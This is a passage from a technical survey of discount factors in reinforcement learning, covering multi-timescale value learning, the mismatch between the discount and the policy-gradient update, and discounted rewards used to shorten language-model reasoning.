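The hyperbolic agents in the previous section learned values for many discount factors and combined them with weights the designer fixed in advance. Other algorithms with several discount factors either build a long-horizon value from shorter-horizon ones or let the agent learn which horizon to act on.

### Splitting a long horizon into shorter ones

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, split a value function into parts that an agent can learn separately. Their method, TD(Δ), uses an increasing sequence of discount factors, γ₀ < γ₁ < … < γ_Z. The agent learns the ordinary value function for γ₀ and, for each later discount factor, only the difference from the one before:

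W_z(s) = V_{γ_z}(s) − V_{γ_{z−1}}(s)

Adding all the differences to the value at γ₀ gives the value at γ_Z, the longest horizon. To get an equation for W_z, subtract the Bellman equation for γ_{z−1} from the one for γ_z. The reward cancels, which leaves

W_z(s) = E[(γ_z − γ_{z−1}) V_{γ_{z−1}}(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)]

This is an ordinary discounted problem in which the value at the next shorter horizon replaces the reward. For a state that leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 each time, the values at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 are 10 and 100, so the difference is 90. The right-hand side is 0.09 × 10 + 0.99 × 90, which is also 90.

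Splitting the value function does not improve learning by itself. Romoff and colleagues proved that with a linear model and the same settings for every part, the parts add up to exactly what ordinary temporal-difference learning would produce. Any gain has to come from giving the parts different settings. For example, a short-horizon part can learn from only a few observed rewards at a time, which reduces noise. The longer-horizon parts then build on its estimates, so any errors in those estimates carry over.

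The researchers added TD(Δ) to PPO and doubled the horizon from each part to the next, up to γ = 0.99. They trained it on nine Atari games, with ten runs per game. The table shows six of the games. "Larger PPO" is ordinary PPO with a value network as big as the one in TD(Δ).

| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | PPO | Larger PPO | PPO with TD(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13.5 | 21,038 | 23,511 | 29,014 |
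| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.3 | 1,888 | 1,876 | 2,241 |
| Q*bert | 12.3 | 11,735 | 10,594 | 13,092 |
| Frostbite | 5.0 | 294 | 299 | 304 |
| Zaxxon | 1.2 | 7,366 | 7,006 | 3,291 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.1 | 3,408 | 2,870 | 2,440 |

TD(Δ) improved performance where rewards were frequent and hurt it in the two games where rewards were rarest. Lengthening the shortest horizon in those two games brought the scores back to about the level of PPO, so the designer had to tune several discount factors instead of one. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) extended TD(Δ) to Q-learning from stored experience, as a baseline for its own method.

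In a related construction, Tang and colleagues wrote the value at a discount factor γ′ as an infinite series built from the value at a lower discount factor γ. Each added term multiplies the bound on the error by (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ). This factor is one half when γ′ has twice the horizon of γ. When γ is 0.9 and γ′ is 0.99, the factor is 0.9, so reducing the bound a hundredfold takes 44 terms. Each term also adds noise when the agent estimates it from samples. In a ten-state test, the error fell over the first few terms and later rose slightly.

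### A value network with γ as an input

TD(Δ) still needs a list of discount factors. Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2019), in *Gamma-Nets*, removed the list by giving γ to the value network as an input alongside the state, as Xu and colleagues had done in their meta-gradient agent. One observed transition can train such a network for any γ, because the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γV(s′, γ) − V(s, γ)

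requires only the reward and the two states.

If training drew γ uniformly between 0 and 1, half of the sampled discount factors would have a horizon shorter than two steps, and only 1% would have a horizon above 100. Sherstan and colleagues therefore sampled some discount factors uniformly in γ and others uniformly in horizon. They also multiplied each error by 1−γ, because long-horizon returns are usually larger and could otherwise dominate training. This scaling did not help consistently across Atari games.

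In one test, a person steered a robot arm around a wire maze while the network predicted the speed of the shoulder joint. At three of the four horizons, its total error was lower than that of a predictor trained only for that γ (for example, 602 against 822 at γ = 0.967). At γ = 0.99 its error was slightly higher. But on Atari, training separate networks for a few fixed discount factors and interpolating between them gave better predictions. The main advantage of the single network is therefore its compactness. All the tests concerned prediction under a fixed policy, so they do not show whether an agent would act better with such a network.

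### Agent57 and the choice of γ for each episode

In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) let an agent choose among policies with different discount factors. They trained it with 32 pairs of settings, each combining a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999 with an exploration rate, which is the weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The highest discount factors go with little or no bonus.

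At the start of each episode, the agent's pair is chosen by a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks among options whose payoffs it can learn only by trying them. The agent keeps that pair until the episode ends. The algorithm favours the pair with the highest average score in recent episodes, after adding a bonus for pairs it has rarely tried. The score is undiscounted, so the evaluation discount is 1 even though every policy trains with a lower γ.

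Skiing shows why a single γ is inconvenient. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the game gives its only reward at the end of the run. A consequence 1,000 steps away has 0.004% of its full weight at γ = 0.99 and 90% at γ = 0.9999. The bandit soon settled on a high γ in Skiing. In Hero it generally preferred a low γ with a lot of exploration. In four other games, including Gravitar and Beam Rider, it moved from low to high values during training, much like the schedules that designers set by hand.

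Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. It passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, for Skiing. Later agents learned much faster. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the agent MEME scored about 862,000 in Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored about 2,800 after 1 billion.

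Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested how much the choice of γ contributed by adding a bandit that chose only the discount factor to R2D2, an earlier agent without exploration bonuses. The number of games above the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54, and the median score rose from 1,458% to 2,358% of the human level. A fixed γ of 0.9999 also did well in Skiing, averaging −4,596 against the human score of −4,337, but it made learning very unstable across the full set of games.

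Part of the gain may come from learning values at several horizons, which helped Fedus and colleagues' agent even though it didn't select among them. Adding the bandit brought a smaller improvement to a version of Agent57's predecessor that already learned many policies and chose among them at random.

### Several time scales in dopamine neurons

Animal research offers another reason to try several discount factors. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern resembling the temporal-difference error. If the brain used a single γ, a longer delay between a cue and the reward it predicts should reduce every neuron's response to the cue by the same proportion.

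Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested this in eight mice. Each of four odours signalled that water would arrive after a set delay of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The responses of 50 dopamine neurons shrank as the delay grew, at clearly different rates. Two example neurons had discount factors of 0.72 and 0.34 per second, so a reward three seconds away kept 37% of its weight in the first and 4% in the second. An exponential curve generally fitted single neurons better than a hyperbolic one. A neuron's discount factor in this task correlated with its discount factor in a second task, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell.

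Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, also found a range of discount factors in mice, using delays of up to six seconds. Their supplement lists 43 identified neurons in six animals. The discount factors may adapt to experience. They fell when the researchers removed the longest delay (p = 0.04), but removing the shortest had no clear effect (p = 0.3).

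An agent with several discount factors can separate the size of a reward from its delay. A reward R that is t steps away has value Rγ^t, so a high value at one γ could mean a small reward soon or a large one later. But the ratio of the values at 0.9 and 0.5 is 1.8^t, which depends only on the delay. In a 2023 preprint, Masset and colleagues used this in a simulated maze with two choice points. The rewards that mattered were far from one point and close to the other, and small random rewards obscured them. After limited experience, an agent with one discount factor chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 94% for an agent with two. The second agent did better because it could be far-sighted at the first point and short-sighted at the second.

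The recordings show that different neurons encode different time scales, but not how a mouse combines them when it makes a choice.

### A gate that weights the horizons in each state

Samiei and colleagues built an agent that learns this combination. They first measured how the best single γ depends on the task, using a grid with 40 rewards in two clusters. The best horizon was 16 steps when the clusters were tight and 32 steps when they were scattered. It was also longer when there were fewer rewards.

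Their adaptive agent keeps ten tables of action values, one for each discount factor: the nine with horizons from 2 to 512 steps, and γ = 1. A small network, the gate, looks at the agent's position and orientation and gives each table a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest mixed value:

Q_mix(s, a) = Σ_i w_i(s) Q_i(s, a)

The gate learns from an undiscounted temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the next mixed value minus the current mixed value. The gate shifts weight towards tables whose values are above the mixed value when this error is positive, and towards tables whose values are below it when the error is negative.

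The agent faced three grid tasks in a row, with 4,000 episodes of each:

- Foraging has 40 items worth 1 each and a limit of 5,000 steps.
- Goal reaching has a goal worth 40, 40 lava cells that cost 0.1 each, and a limit of 2,500 steps.
- Four Rooms has a jackpot worth 36 that disappears after 2,116 steps, eight items worth 0.5 each, and a limit of 6,250 steps.

The table compares the best horizons for agents with a single γ with the horizons that the gate favoured over ten random seeds.

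| Task | Best single horizon (steps) | Horizons the gate favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 16 and 32 | 2 to 32 |
| Goal reaching | 32 to 512 | 8 to 512, except in seeds 5 and 18 |
| Four Rooms | 128, with 32 and 64 close behind | 128 in two seeds, 64 in one, 32 in one, poor choices in five |

(The paper describes only nine of the ten seeds for Four Rooms.)

Samiei and colleagues conclude that the method finds effective discount factors, but they count wide ranges as effective. In goal reaching, seven of the ten discount factors qualify, and the trained gate was right in eight seeds, compared with about seven expected from picking at random. In Four Rooms, three of the ten qualify, and the gate favoured one of them in four seeds. The evidence is better for foraging, where the paper reports no exceptions.

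It is also hard to judge the gate's choices from the returns. They stayed between 36 and 40 in every run, but in Four Rooms the jackpot alone is worth 36, and the agent often missed some of the smaller rewards. It did collect the jackpot in every seed, including some in which an agent using only the gate's favoured γ missed it. The mixture may therefore help in some way beyond picking one horizon.

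The agent also did not have to detect task changes itself. The researchers reset its exploration and learning rates at each switch and chose a suitable learning rate for each task. They have not yet compared their method with others that adapt γ.

The theoretical argument for the gate assumes that the table with the best horizon also comes closest to satisfying the undiscounted Bellman equation. But an accurate table for γ = 1 satisfies that equation exactly in every task, so under this assumption γ = 1 would always be best. In the experiments, it was never among the best. If the gate favored shorter horizons, it was probably because the values for γ = 1 were still inaccurate.

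### What discount factor such an agent has

An agent that uses TD(Δ) has the discount factor γ_Z, because the parts it learns add up to the ordinary value function for γ_Z. Agent57 uses a single γ within each episode but may change it between episodes. An agent that mixes values learned with different γs has a discount curve instead of a single γ. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) models an agent as a set of "micro-agents", each with its own γ, and the agent as a whole discounts hyperbolically.

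With a gate, there is a separate curve for each state. In state s, a reward t steps away has the weight

d_s(t) = Σ_i w_i(s) γ_i^t

The gate's weights alone can be misleading about how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the gate puts 90% of the weight on γ = 0.5 and 10% on γ = 0.998. The weights on future rewards then add up to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 500, or about 52 steps, and a reward 100 steps away still has 8% of its full weight. The average discount factor is 0.55, which would suggest a horizon of only about two steps.

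The agent judges all its actions in a given state by the same curve, but the curves for different states can conflict. Suppose that in state A the agent can take a reward of 5 and stop, or move on to state B. In B it can take 1 at once or wait five steps for 10. The gate puts all its weight on γ = 0.99 in A and on γ = 0.5 in B. From A, moving on and then waiting looks best, with a value of 9.4. But once the agent is in B, it values the 10 at 0.31 and takes the 1.

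Samiei and colleagues' agent would avoid the worst of this, because all its tables learn the values of the policy it follows. After enough experience, the table for γ = 0.99 would value moving on at 0.99, since the agent takes the 1 in B, so the agent would take the 5 in A. It would still miss the 10 that an agent with a constant γ of 0.99 would have earned. The variable discounts of White and Pitis do not cause such conflicts, because they are attached to transitions. The relative weights of the rewards after B are therefore the same whether the agent plans from A or B.

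Samiei and colleagues trained the gate on an undiscounted error, and Agent57's bandit selects by undiscounted score. In both systems the designer's objective has an evaluation discount of 1, and the agent adjusts its horizon to pursue that objective, so the short horizon in B does not mean that the designer prefers early rewards there. Someone who tried to infer a discount factor from the gated agent's choices would find the agent patient in some states and impatient in others.

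## What discounted policy-gradient methods optimise

The first disagreement about the discount factor is whether the γ in an agent's code defines the objective the agent pursues. In Q-learning it does, as the two-loop task showed. The question is harder for policy-gradient methods such as PPO, because their usual code does not follow the gradient of the discounted return, and in some tasks it does not follow the gradient of any objective.

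### Two uses of γ

A policy-gradient method estimates the gradient of an objective, which is the direction in the policy's parameters θ that increases the objective fastest, and takes a small step that way. In an episodic task, the discounted objective J_γ(θ) is the expected discounted return from the start of the episode. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2000, gives its gradient:

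∇J_γ(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t · q_γ(S_t, A_t) · ∇log π_θ(A_t|S_t)]

where t counts from 0. The last factor is the direction in θ that makes the chosen action more probable, and the action value q_γ determines how strongly to move that way.

γ has two uses here. Inside q_γ, it sets how much an action's later consequences count relative to its immediate ones. The outer weight, γ^t, sets how much the whole decision counts. A decision at step 500 can affect only rewards after step 500, which matter little to a return measured from the start. At γ = 0.99, its outer weight is 0.0066.

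Most implementations keep the inner γ and drop the outer one, so they follow

F(θ) = E[Σ_t q_γ(S_t, A_t) · ∇log π_θ(A_t|S_t)]

*Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) suggests that algorithms may omit the outer weight for efficiency, since an algorithm that applied it would learn almost nothing from the later steps of an episode.

Whether F omits a discount it needs or includes one it shouldn't depends on the objective. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) follows Schulman and colleagues in treating the undiscounted total as the goal and γ as a setting of the algorithm. Under that objective, the outer weight should be 1, and the γ inside the action value is the error. If the designer wants to maximise the discounted return, the inner γ is correct and F lacks the outer one.

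### An update with no objective

Nota and Thomas (2020, revised October 2026) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that, in general, F is not the gradient of any third objective either.

Their counterexample has two decisions. In the first state, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and the episode ends either way. The agent takes the useful action with probability σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. With σ′ for the slope of σ, the candidate updates are:

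| Parameter | Gradient of discounted return | Usual update, F | Gradient of undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) |
| θ₂ | γσ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |

The usual update takes its first component from the discounted gradient and its second from the undiscounted one. For any smooth function, differentiating by θ₁ and then θ₂ gives the same result as the reverse order. If F were a gradient, its cross-derivatives would therefore be equal, but they differ by

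∂F₂/∂θ₁ − ∂F₁/∂θ₂ = (1−γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

which is positive at every θ when γ is below 1. So no function has F as its gradient, even in a small region.

Suppose that γ = 0.5 and that both probabilities rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Adding up F along the way gives 0.54 if the first probability rises first and 0.36 if the second does. If F were the gradient of some objective, both sums would equal the increase in that objective. At γ = 0.99, the two sums are 0.599 and 0.595.

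The lack of an objective does no harm in this example. Both components of F are positive, so the update makes both useful actions more likely and increases the return with or without discounting. Temporal-difference learning is not generally a gradient method either, and it still converges in important cases.

### An update that approaches the worst policy

Another example from Nota and Thomas shows that the usual update can produce a bad policy. The agent makes two choices in every episode, but a single parameter controls both, so the agent takes action 1 with the same probability p each time. The second choice also determines a final reward.

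| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for first choice | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for second choice | −2 | +2 |
| Final reward, set by second choice | +100 | −100 |

At γ = 0, action 1 is better by 2 at the first choice but worse by 4 at the second, because the final reward does not count. The usual update weights the two choices equally, so the agent approaches a policy that always takes action 2. This policy has a discounted return of −1 and an undiscounted return of −99, whereas always taking action 1 would give +1 and +99. With the outer weight, only the first choice would count and the agent would learn action 1.

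Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar cases exist with γ at 0.99 or higher. One such case has 100 uneventful steps between the two choices and 500 between the second choice and the final reward. At γ = 0.99, the final reward then adds or subtracts only 0.66 at the second choice, so action 2 is better there by about 2.7. This outweighs action 1's advantage of 2 at the first choice, so the usual update again favours action 2. Yet the discounted return is about 0.51 for always taking action 1 and about −0.51 for always taking action 2.

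The damage depends on whether states share parameters. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that if the policy has separate parameters for each state, the usual update converges to the best discounted return, assuming exact updates and a task that can start in any state. In each state, the update favours the action with the higher discounted value, and the weight on the state affects only how fast this happens. In this case, the inner γ defines the agent's goal. When states share parameters, as they do in a neural network, an update for one state can change the policy in others, so the weights help determine which policy is learned.

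### What the usual update leaves out

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, identifies the missing part. For any γ, the undiscounted return is a weighted sum of discounted values:

J(θ) = Σ_s d(s)v_γ(s), where d(s) = P(S₀ = s) + (1−γ) Σ_{t≥1} P(S_t = s)

A change in the policy can affect both the values and the weights d(s), so the gradient of J has two parts:

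∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s)∇v_γ(s) + Σ_s v_γ(s)∇d(s)

The first part is exactly F, so the usual update omits the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. Algorithms usually drop the same effect from the average-reward gradient. In the example with the final reward of ±100, the first part is −2p(1−p) and the second is 200p(1−p), so the missing part is a hundred times as large as the update and has the opposite sign.

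If the policy had no influence on which states the agent visits, the second part would be zero and F would be the undiscounted gradient. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, used a condition of this kind to argue that some supposedly discounted algorithms are better suited to average reward. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the argument to episodic tasks, again assuming that changing the policy does not affect the distribution of states. Few tasks meet this condition. A robot's actions, for example, largely determine where it goes next.

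The second part contains the factor 1−γ, because the starting states do not depend on the policy. Nota uses this to prove that the usual update can reach a point where the gradient of the undiscounted return is zero, if γ rises towards 1 as the step size shrinks. The gap 1−γ must shrink at least in proportion to the step size, so halving the step size requires at least doubling the effective horizon. This is a theoretical reason to raise γ during training, but the proof requires exact updates and smoothness conditions that neural networks rarely meet.

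### Eight popular algorithms

Nota and Thomas reviewed every policy-gradient algorithm in stable-baselines, a widely used software library: A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, TD3, TRPO and SAC. All eight omit the outer weight from their policy updates, but only one of the papers points this out. The A3C and ACKTR papers mistakenly present the expression without this weight as a gradient of the expected discounted return. The SAC paper states that such methods optimise average reward, but Thomas's result supports this only under certain conditions. Nota and Thomas consider statements in three more of the papers misleading.

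Nota and Thomas made claims that were too broad in the 2019 version of their paper. They wrote that the update of most policy-gradient methods is not the gradient of any function, and they counted three papers with errors instead of two. The revision limits the theorem to updates that sum over whole episodes, use exact action values and rely on fresh experience from the current policy. PPO and TRPO collect a batch of experience and then improve a temporary objective built from it, which does have a gradient. DDPG, TD3 and SAC learn from stored experience, and SAC also rewards randomness. The theorem therefore does not establish what these complete algorithms optimise.

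### Why PPO does better with γ below 1

Setting γ to 1 would remove the mismatch caused by the missing weight and give the undiscounted objective that most designers use for evaluation, but it can reduce performance. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, using simulated robots with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They trained PPO with γ at 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, with 30 runs and a separately tuned learning rate for each setting. Although they judged the agents by undiscounted return, the best γ was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually reduced performance.

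Reduced noise is the obvious explanation, and Zhang and colleagues designed three further tests to find out whether it is the whole one.

The first test changed how PPO's value network learns. Standard PPO trains the network on returns that contain the randomness of every later reward. A modified version used only the next reward and the network's own estimate for the next state. At γ = 1, the modified version beat standard PPO in four tasks, so this randomness was part of the problem. But the modified version also did better with γ below 1.

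In the second test, they reset the simulator to the same state several times, tried extra actions and averaged the results. With accurate value estimates, the averaging could only reduce noise. The extra data generally did no harm at γ = 0.99 but made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks at γ = 1. The network had not trained on the extra states it was evaluating, and its estimates probably generalised to them less well at γ = 1.

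The third test replaced discounting with a fixed horizon: the agent added up the next H rewards at full weight and ignored the rest. Changing H changes what the network must predict without multiplying the noise by γ. Zhang and colleagues compared two designs:

- When the network learned only the horizons up to H, the best H was usually below 1,024.
- When it always learned all horizons up to 1,024 and the agent used the prediction for H, the full 1,024 was almost always among the best choices.

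A shorter horizon thus helped only when it also reduced what the network's shared layers had to represent. Consistent with this, a calculation without sampling noise found that in a simple 100-state process with random features, the average relative error of the best possible linear estimate of the values increased with γ.

These experiments support the view of γ as an aid to learning and identify easier representation as a benefit besides lower noise. The size of the effect depends on the task. In a smaller comparison of PPO at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found little difference overall, though 0.99 was better on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

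### Restoring the outer weight

Zhang and colleagues also considered designers who do want to maximise the discounted return. They put γ^t back into PPO's policy update and compared this corrected version with standard PPO on 12 combinations of robot and γ. Standard PPO achieved a higher discounted return in eight of them, even though the corrected version is meant to maximise it.

They suspected that late steps help the network learn useful features, even when those steps hardly affect the score. To test this, they gave the corrected agent a second policy output that shared the network's lower layers but never controlled the robot. They trained this output with weight 1−γ^t, the part that the correction removes. Adding it improved on the corrected version in all eight cases and roughly matched standard PPO in five.

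They then made the late steps misleading by reversing the sign of every reward once γ^t fell below 0.05. At γ = 0.95 this happens at step 59, so about 94% of the steps in a full 1,000-step episode have reversed rewards, although these steps carry only about 5% of the discounted weight. Standard PPO lost by a large margin to the corrected version and to the one with the extra output in 10 of the 12 cases. PPO gives all steps equal weight, so it learned mainly from the reversed rewards, which barely counted in its score. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the γ in PPO's code does not make it optimise discounted return.

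Other corrections are meant to keep the late data useful. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes an averaging correction, which weights each state instead of applying γ^t to each sample. According to Wang and colleagues, this reduces noise but requires training another network to estimate the weights. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that small or adaptive learning rates, and penalties that keep the new policy close to the old one, already reduce the bias.

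### When the mismatch is small

Wang and colleagues derived bounds on how far the states in the training data can differ from those that the discounted gradient calls for. For episodic tasks, suppose that under every policy and from every state, the episode has at least probability 1−α of ending within m steps. If D_γ(s) is state s's share of the discounted weight and D(s) is its share of the collected data, then

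Σ_s |D_γ(s) − D(s)| ≤ 2L(1−γ), where L = m/(1−α)

The mismatch therefore shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ. However, L is also an upper limit on expected episode length, and the sum on the left can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if L is less than the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and L = 10, the bound is 0.2, which means that at most 10% of the weight is on the wrong states. At the same γ, L = 1,000 gives an uninformative bound of 20, and γ would have to be 0.9999 to bring it back to 0.2.

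The bound is thus reassuring for short episodes, where discounting changes little anyway. In an episode of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps have 63% of the discounted weight but supply only 10% of the data. This mismatch may be harmless if late states resemble early ones, as they might for a robot that runs steadily. For continuing tasks, Wang and colleagues account for this with a bound that is small when the agent's state stops depending on its starting state in much less time than the effective horizon.

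They also trained neural-network agents on three small tasks. The usual and corrected updates generally produced more similar behaviour as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, the usual update often learned faster, though in a cliff-walking task the corrected one sometimes improved faster at first.

Theorists have not settled on which update to study. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, keep the outer weight in their proofs but acknowledge that PPO ignores it and that omitting it is "not harmful". This fits many benchmark results, but the worst-policy example and the reversed rewards show that it is not always true. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also keeps the outer weight, so its analysis matches the usual code only at γ = 1, where both uses of γ multiply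 by 1. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, point out that recent policy-gradient work on language models uses γ = 1, which most earlier convergence theory does not cover.

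## Discounting in the training of language models

Designers nearly always use γ = 1 when they train language models, and those who choose a lower value usually want shorter answers. Their experiments show that the effect depends on how much γ discounts reward per step and on where in the update it is applied.

### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this process fits a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model, which gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The next state is the old one with the new token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a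 maximum length.

The reward is usually zero until the end, when a grader scores the whole response. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, or a second model trained to predict human judgements. If the final reward R arrives k tokens after a given token, the return at that token is γ^k R.

### Why γ is usually 1

Discounting keeps the return finite in a continuing task, but a language model's response always ends, so its return is finite without discounting. With γ = 1 and a single final reward R, every token has a return of R, however long the response is. The usual default for Atari, γ = 0.99, would work badly here. It would reduce the weight of a reward 2,000 tokens away to about two billionths, so the opening steps of a long argument would get almost no credit for a correct answer.

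Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, also has no obvious place for a per-token discount. It samples several responses to the same prompt, compares each response's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

At γ = 1, the model's training gives equal weight to all rewards within the episode and no weight to anything that happens after it. Suppose two programs pass their tests, but one fails a month later and the other keeps working. If the grader only runs the tests, both programs get the same return. A grader could mark down fragile code, but the concern for the future would then come from the reward rather than from γ.

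Training at γ = 1 can still affect length. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analysed PPO with γ = 1 and with λ, the second parameter of generalized advantage estimation, below 1. PPO averages its loss over the T tokens of a response, and they show that this average is roughly proportional to

−R′/(T(1−λ))

where R′ is the final reward minus the value estimate just before it. When R′ is positive, a shorter response has a lower loss, and when R′ is negative, a longer one does. They conclude that PPO favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. When they trained a model on four problems it could not solve, its responses grew longer as the loss fell. The argument compares the sizes of losses, while training follows their gradients, so it is suggestive but does not prove how a model will change.

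Fatemi and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight competition problems from the MATH dataset. Its average response over four benchmarks shrank from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on the three mathematics tests and rose from 40.6% to 53.1% on science questions. They recommend using λ to encourage brevity, because a γ below 1 also adds to the temporal-difference errors and may make training worse.

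### How discounting trades accuracy for length

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a γ slightly below 1. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A correct response of n tokens then has a return of γ^(n−1) from the start. If p is the probability of a correct response, the expected return is

J = p · E[γ^(n−1) | correct]

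When γ is very close to 1, γ^(n−1) is approximately 1 − (1−γ)(n−1). Averaging over the correct responses replaces n with their mean length, L:

J ≈ p(1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

If no response is longer than H tokens, the error is at most (H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)²/2.

Consider one policy that is right 80% of the time with answers of 2,001 tokens, and another that is right 78% of the time with answers of 1,001 tokens. At γ = 0.99999, the approximation gives 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 for the first and 0.78 × 0.99 = 0.772 for the second, so the more accurate policy wins. At γ = 0.9999 the approximation is rougher, but the exact powers are easy to compute if every correct answer has the stated length:

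0.80 × 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.655

0.78 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.706

The shorter, less accurate policy now wins. The two policies tie when γ¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.78/0.80, which gives a γ of about 0.999975 and an effective horizon of about 40,000 tokens, roughly twenty times the length of the longer answer. When two policies are nearly equal in accuracy, even a discount with a horizon far beyond the end of the response can determine which one wins.

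Ayoub and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, a γ close enough to 1 selects a policy with the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct answers. Such a policy is Blackwell-optimal within the set. They also derive a bound on how close γ has to be, but it depends on the number of states, and the states here include every possible sequence of tokens, so the bound does not help in choosing γ.

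The theorem concerns only the length of correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0 whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000, so discounting gives the model no direct reason to keep wrong answers short. A fixed penalty per token, a common alternative, would apply to wrong answers as well.

### Ayoub and colleagues' experiments

Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO with the reward

γ^K × (correctness reward) + (formatting reward)

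where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They left the final answer out of K because discounting the whole response lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model sometimes dropped the tags that the grader needed, or left zeros off long numbers.

A model that changes too quickly under this reward can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The researchers therefore penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy, which they regularly replaced with the current model. Where necessary, they adjusted the number of sampled responses so that the discounted and undiscounted runs trained on similar numbers of tokens.

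The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and MATH. They trained Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B on part of DeepScaleR, another collection of mathematics problems, and then evaluated them on four other tests. Each table cell gives the result without discounting and then with it.

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 |
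| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 |
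| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy hardly changed except on the two smallest tests. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so a ten-point gain there is four problems. Their choice of γ also favoured this outcome, because they reported the value with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. The results show that a suitable γ existed for each model, but not that any value near 1 would work.

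A sweep over γ with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K confirmed the trade-off. Lower values reliably shortened responses, but discounting too heavily reduced accuracy.

GRPO may push towards brevity more strongly than the formula for J suggests, because the standard version divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. If all the sampled answers are correct, their advantages are zero without discounting, but discounting makes their rewards differ by length, and the division magnifies that difference. In a group of two correct answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 2,000, the advantages are equal and opposite, and they are as large at γ = 0.99999 as at 0.9999.

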